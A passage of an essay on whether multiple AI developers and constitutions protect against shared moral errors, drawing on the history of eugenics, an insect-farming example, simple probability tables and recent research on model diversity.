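One reader of the LessWrong version of the essay objected that it misrepresents its main target, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. The reader took the proposal to mean that AI would act only where people's values already fit together, and would not force them to agree.

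A bigger difficulty is that managing conflict mainly protects groups that can cause it. Leibo and colleagues accept that social stability can rest on coercion or habit as well as consent. The people in Virginia's institutions posed no threat to stability, so a society could have gone on sterilising them while settling its other disagreements peacefully. Leibo and colleagues could reply that power should be shared more widely, but their approach gives little reason to expect communities to notice someone all of them have left out.

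*A Thousand AI Constitutions*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that separate companies are not enough. Each company now trains its AI using one constitution, a document that describes the values and behaviour the company intends the AI to have. The paper proposes that each company instead build many AIs from many constitutions with different moral values. It argues that this would reduce risk, increase political legitimacy, produce benefits that no single set of values could, and avoid locking one set in. Like Lehrer and Leibo and colleagues, the paper asks for AI systems with different values and not just different owners, which addresses the gap between premise 1 (institutions decide separately) and premise 2 (separate inquirers seldom make the same mistake). It also makes each company responsible for variety, which would then not depend on rival companies happening to disagree.

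### How many different views are enough

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* tries to estimate how many people should share power after AI has transformed the world. One benefit of sharing power is that equals can argue with each other, while a dictator hears only flattery. Forethought thinks ten to a hundred powerful people would provide most of this benefit. Another benefit is that someone with a rare moral view, which might contain an insight everyone else has missed, is more likely to have enough power to develop it. This benefit keeps growing up to about 10,000 people. Overall, the article's models put the best number between 10,000 and a million, though it warns that the figures depend heavily on guesses.

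A few randomly chosen people are unlikely to include anyone who holds a rare view. If a share *f* of people hold a view, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen people holds it is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| Number of people with power | View held by 1 in 10 | View held by 1 in 100 | View held by 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

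If five people each controlled one company's AI, probably none of them would share a view held by fewer than one person in ten. Forethought assumes that powerful people differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do, but admits that members of small groups are usually more alike. The leaders of AI companies have similar careers and know many of the same people, so they are probably even less likely to include someone with such a view, unless it is common in their circle.

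### Separate companies, similar answers

Premise 1 holds fairly well for AI developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have separate managements and write their own rules, although Google owns a minority stake in Anthropic. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, only Anthropic and OpenAI publish stand-alone documents that set out values for training. The two companies did not have to agree on what these documents say.

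A powerful customer can still put pressure on all competing AI developers. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded the right to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department then designated it a supply chain risk, which it had never done to an American company. Anthropic's refusal shows that a developer can act on its own judgement, but the department's response showed competitors the consequences they might face for doing the same. Claude's constitution had no part in the dispute, since it doesn't govern military uses.

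Companies may also copy each other. In *Claude's New Constitution*, Fattahi (2026) predicted that other leading developers would face pressure to publish similar documents within a year. If they publish them, they could copy the assumptions along with the format, as colleges may have done when they copied each other's eugenics courses.

Premise 2 is much weaker, given how often rival companies' models choose the same wrong answer. Different constitutions don't necessarily help. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution*, written by an OpenAI employee, reports that ChatGPT's and Claude's responses to the same prompts were "more similar than different", although the two companies' published documents are quite unlike each other. One exception was that ChatGPT would make fun of a professor's height and baldness. The comparison was informal, but it suggests that training text and methods can matter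 more than the published document.

### Who gains by exposing a moral error

Premise 3 is that rivals gain by exposing one another's errors. If a company's model recommends dangerous doses of a drug, a competitor can publish the evidence and win customers, who want correct doses and can check them. Forethought's 2024 article says that competition encourages safer AI only to the extent that customers want safety and can tell which systems are safe. Neither condition holds when customers share a moral error, because they don't want the correction and would probably see a model that offered it as preachy or faulty.

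If nearly all customers wrongly believed that the suffering of fish doesn't matter, a developer whose model raised the subject whenever someone asked for a fish recipe would lose business to rivals whose models didn't. It could gain business only if many customers already had doubts. Benchmarks might make this worse. Singer and Garzino Demo point out in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) that public rankings reward whichever single model scores highest. If the people who write a test of moral judgement share the error, a model that avoids it will lose marks.

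People and organisations that don't depend on those customers, such as academics, charities or religious bodies, are therefore more likely to expose a shared error. The Catholic Church could condemn eugenic sterilisation partly because it didn't need the approval of eugenicists or their funders.

It is also unclear what would count as exposing a moral error, since no experiment can settle a moral question. A critic could show that the model's verdict relies on a false factual claim, such as that fish have no pain receptors, but the developer could correct the claim and keep the verdict. A critic could also show that the model is inconsistent, for instance if it favours protecting lobsters but not crabs when the evidence about both is the same. This proves that something is wrong but not which verdict to change, and the developer could restore consistency by making the model favour protecting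 neither. Or a critic could show that the verdict depends on something irrelevant, such as whether the word "livestock" or "creatures" appears in the question. People with very different values could accept this as a fault, so it may be the most useful kind of evidence. But a model's defence of a terrible policy could still be stable, consistent and factually accurate.

Premise 4 is that inquirers drop errors once someone has exposed them. Developers can retrain a model much faster than a university can replace its professors, but only if they want to. The models they use as graders also tend to favour mistakes like their own. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave models different roles and tried to push them towards extreme moral positions. Commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude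 were hard to push into harmful positions, but this rigidity also made them harder to correct if they were already wrong. Models with openly available weights were easier to influence and expressed a wider range of views. The researchers prefer this variety, but a model that is easy to influence can presumably be talked out of good views as well as bad ones.

### An example with five developers

Suppose that companies farm trillions of insects for animal feed, and fifty governments must decide whether to regulate how the insects live and die. Each government consults models from five developers. All five advise that insects have no moral claims, and the governments defer to them. Suppose also that this advice is wrong.

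The models could easily reach the same conclusion without any contact between the developers. Most writing about insects treats them as pests, food or specimens, and few customers would complain about an answer that dismissed insects' interests. An official who consulted all five models would read five differently worded arguments, some citing different studies, and might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

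Now suppose that each of the fifty governments, judging independently, would have a one in ten chance of protecting insects. About five would do so, and the chance that none would is only 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. If all fifty defer to the models instead, none will protect insects. If half defer and the rest judge independently, the chance that none will is 7%. Real governments influence one another, so the contrast would be less extreme, but the example shows how AI can reduce diversity among institutions that don't build it.

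The governments would also lose a way to correct mistakes. If no country protected insects, nobody could see that a humane insect farm was affordable. A discovery that insects feel pain would change the models' advice if that advice rested on the belief that they don't, but not if the models had reasoned that only beings capable of making agreements have moral claims. Officials would therefore need to ask for the models' reasons as well as their verdict, though a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached that verdict.

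Developers would also have a financial interest in whether AI systems have moral claims, like the tobacco companies in Kuykendall's example. Fattahi notes that Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 was the first document from a major AI company to formally acknowledge that AI might be conscious and have moral status. On this question, at least, one company has publicly taken seriously a possibility that would be inconvenient for its business.

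### How far the historical comparison holds

AI could make a shared moral error worse than the historical ones by spreading it faster and to more kinds of institution at once. American colleges added eugenics courses over many years, and each needed someone to teach them, whereas a developer can take a single day to change the answers that millions of people receive. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that as people hand more decisions to a few similar models, mistakes shared by those models replace the scattered mistakes of many human decision-makers.

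People may also stop forming their own judgements. Frazier (2026), in *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism*, notes that governments and companies have already built AI into their core processes, and expects people to monitor its reasoning less as it becomes more capable. Pearson could attack Davenport's work because he had studied heredity himself. If officials and academics always rely on AI to work through moral questions, fewer of them will be able to recognise a bad answer.

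*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) mathematically models how people's values and AI systems might influence each other over time. In the model, a population's values can converge on a consensus that is worse for most or all of the groups in it. This happens because people influence one another and because the developer's constitution moves everyone's values in the same direction. Values become even harder to change in networks where a few people have very many connections, since those people spread whatever values they are stuck with. The consensus can form without anyone imposing it, as happened when eugenics spread through American colleges.

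In other ways AI would be easier to correct. Historians can't ask Thomas Hunt Morgan why he kept his doubts about eugenics private, but researchers can ask a model the same moral question a thousand times, changing one detail each time, to find out what affects its answer. They can also retrain the model without a set of books and see whether its answer changes. A developer could train a model only on text written before 1930, ask it about sterilisation, and test which methods of questioning reveal the error.

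Today's models have also learned from accounts of eugenics, slavery and other past wrongs, and can describe in detail what went wrong. This should help them recognise a similar policy. But eugenicists also knew about past wrongs, and many grew up in countries that had abolished slavery within living memory. They knew that earlier generations had excluded some people unjustly, but they couldn't tell from this whom they were excluding themselves.

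### The advantages of similar models

Similarity between AI developers also has advantages. Suppose each AI design has a 10% chance of being catastrophically dangerous. If four companies use the same design, the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, but if they use four unrelated designs, it is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Safety research is also easier when there is only one design to understand, because a method that works on one company's model will probably work on the others.

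*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) defends uniformity in hiring. Critics worry that if every employer uses the same algorithm, the people it ranks lowest will never find work. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs stays the same. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, 10 people will be left without a job whether the firms use 1 algorithm or 90. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in the combined effects of many. They accept that several algorithms together contain more information than one, but think a single system combining them could do at least as well, if anyone can build it in practice.

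The reply about jobs doesn't carry over to moral standing. Employers have a fixed number of places, but any number of beings can have moral claims, so five models that share an error can exclude a whole group without admitting anyone else in its place. A combined system could also hide dissent. If it reported only the majority view, officials wouldn't learn that one model of five had classed insects as having moral standing.

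Uniformity is safer in the catastrophe example because the example assumes that one bad system is enough to cause the harm. The same arithmetic favours diversity when a single good system can provide the benefit. If each distinct design has a 10% chance of noticing a moral error that everyone else has missed, the chance that at least one system notices it is 10% with four copies of one design and 34% with four unrelated designs. Forethought's article on moral diversity includes both effects. It supposes that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million people would destroy most of what is valuable if they could. If one person could do this alone, adding people beyond about 10,000 would do more harm than good.

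This suggests that developers should set similar limits on what their models may do but give them more varied moral views. Lehrer similarly argues that the law should regulate what AI systems do but let them express opinions many people find offensive. Actions and opinions are hard to separate completely, because a model that only gives advice can still persuade a government to do something terrible.

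### Ways to make AI systems more varied

Developers can give models different moral outlooks. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained versions of one small model on four constitutions. Three based moral judgment on consequences, duties and virtues respectively, while the fourth required the model to serve humans and accept their authority. Each version learned from 1,000 examples, half of them about safety, and came to endorse the kinds of belief its constitution implied. Some versions trained on only one kind of safety example, such as requests for help with harassment, also became safer on other kinds of request.

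However, some constitutions carried over to new situations better than others, and the ones that produced the safest models after broad training were not always the best after narrow training. A company with a hundred constitutions would therefore have to test each one separately, and some models would probably behave worse than the one it would otherwise have released. Different ethical theories may also have the same omission. A model that adds up consequences and a model that respects duties can both ignore insects if neither theory includes them.

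Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a representative council of 100 Americans, who would serve for two years and approve several constitutions for AI models. The government would buy only models that followed one of them. The council would bring in people from outside the companies, but its members would first train for three months with materials compiled by AI experts in government and industry. Those materials could give all 100 members the same assumptions.

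Training models on different text might address the problem closer to its source. Hodel and West (2025) tested a version of this in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*. AI-written text is spreading across the internet, and models trained on it tend to lose information and repeat their own mistakes. Hodel and West divided a fixed collection of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models. They then pooled and shuffled the new text these models wrote, and divided it among the models for the next round of training. After each round, they measured how well the models predicted genuine text.

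The single model did best at first, because it had all the data. It then deteriorated quickly, and the group of four did best over the ten rounds. The group of sixteen started badly but improved. The advantage of having more models grew with model size and experiment length, and it persisted when the researchers added 10% genuine text in each round.

With this approach, each model learns from less text and so starts out less capable, and a company that accepted this would fall behind its competitors. The experiment also provides little evidence about moral error, because Hodel and West divided the text at random, and a false belief found throughout the collection would have reached every model. To avoid that, developers would need text from communities that disagree. Lehrer describes two small examples, a Catholic assistant trained on Church teaching and a Jewish one that uses only rabbinic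 sources. In 1930 a system like the Catholic one could have given an official a reason to doubt eugenic sterilisation. But such systems have their own errors, and an official would have to be willing to consult one.

Spiro suggests training models not to make the same errors as one another. This is easier for forecasts, because developers can eventually see which forecasts were right. On moral questions, developers would have to penalise agreement itself, which would push models away from correct shared beliefs as well as mistaken ones.

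Another possibility is for one AI to give different people different advice. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated research teams that each made a series of yes-or-no choices, where the value of one choice depended on several others. In each round a team could copy a successful neighbour, change one choice within its own expertise, or ask an AI about the choices suited to a computer. An AI that recommended the same best practice to everyone helped only if teams used it moderately and could treat its part of the problem separately from the rest. Otherwise the teams became too alike too soon and did worse in the long run. Choosing at random among several good recommendations helped only under similar conditions, but advice tailored to each team's other choices helped under a much wider range of conditions.

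Another drawback of personalised advice is that teams must record and share details of their work that they normally leave unstated. The simulated teams could also see how well each strategy performed, whereas nobody can score moral views that way. An AI that fitted its moral advice to each government's existing choices might just endorse those choices.

### Dissent, reversible decisions and different laws

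Governments or companies could pay people, or train models, to argue against whatever the leading models agree on. Singer and Garzino Demo propose something similar for science. They suggest building teams of AI agents that differ in their data and design, and rewarding them for diverging.

*The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) reports an argument by the philosophers Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen that society benefits when some people develop unusual moral visions. Most of these will be mistaken, but a few may be real advances, like those of the first people to oppose slavery. Most funded dissent will therefore be wrong, and officials must still work out which part deserves attention. They may also learn to ignore it. If every government received a dissenting report and none acted on it, they would satisfy a rule about hearing both sides but not Longino's requirement of uptake.

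Governments could also make decisions based on AI advice easier to reverse. A law that followed such advice could expire after five years unless legislators renewed it, and a few officials could keep reviewing cases without AI so that the skill isn't lost. These measures would take time and money, make it harder for businesses to plan, and do nothing for people already harmed.

Letting countries or states follow different rules would limit the harm if at least some avoided the error, and would let people compare the results. When countries left the gold standard at different times, others could see what happened. But such comparisons can show only a policy's costs and effects, and people would still have to decide whether the effects on insects mattered morally. Companies could also move their farms to wherever the rules were weakest. And if every legislature consults the same five models,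 lawmakers may reach similar conclusions and pass similar laws.
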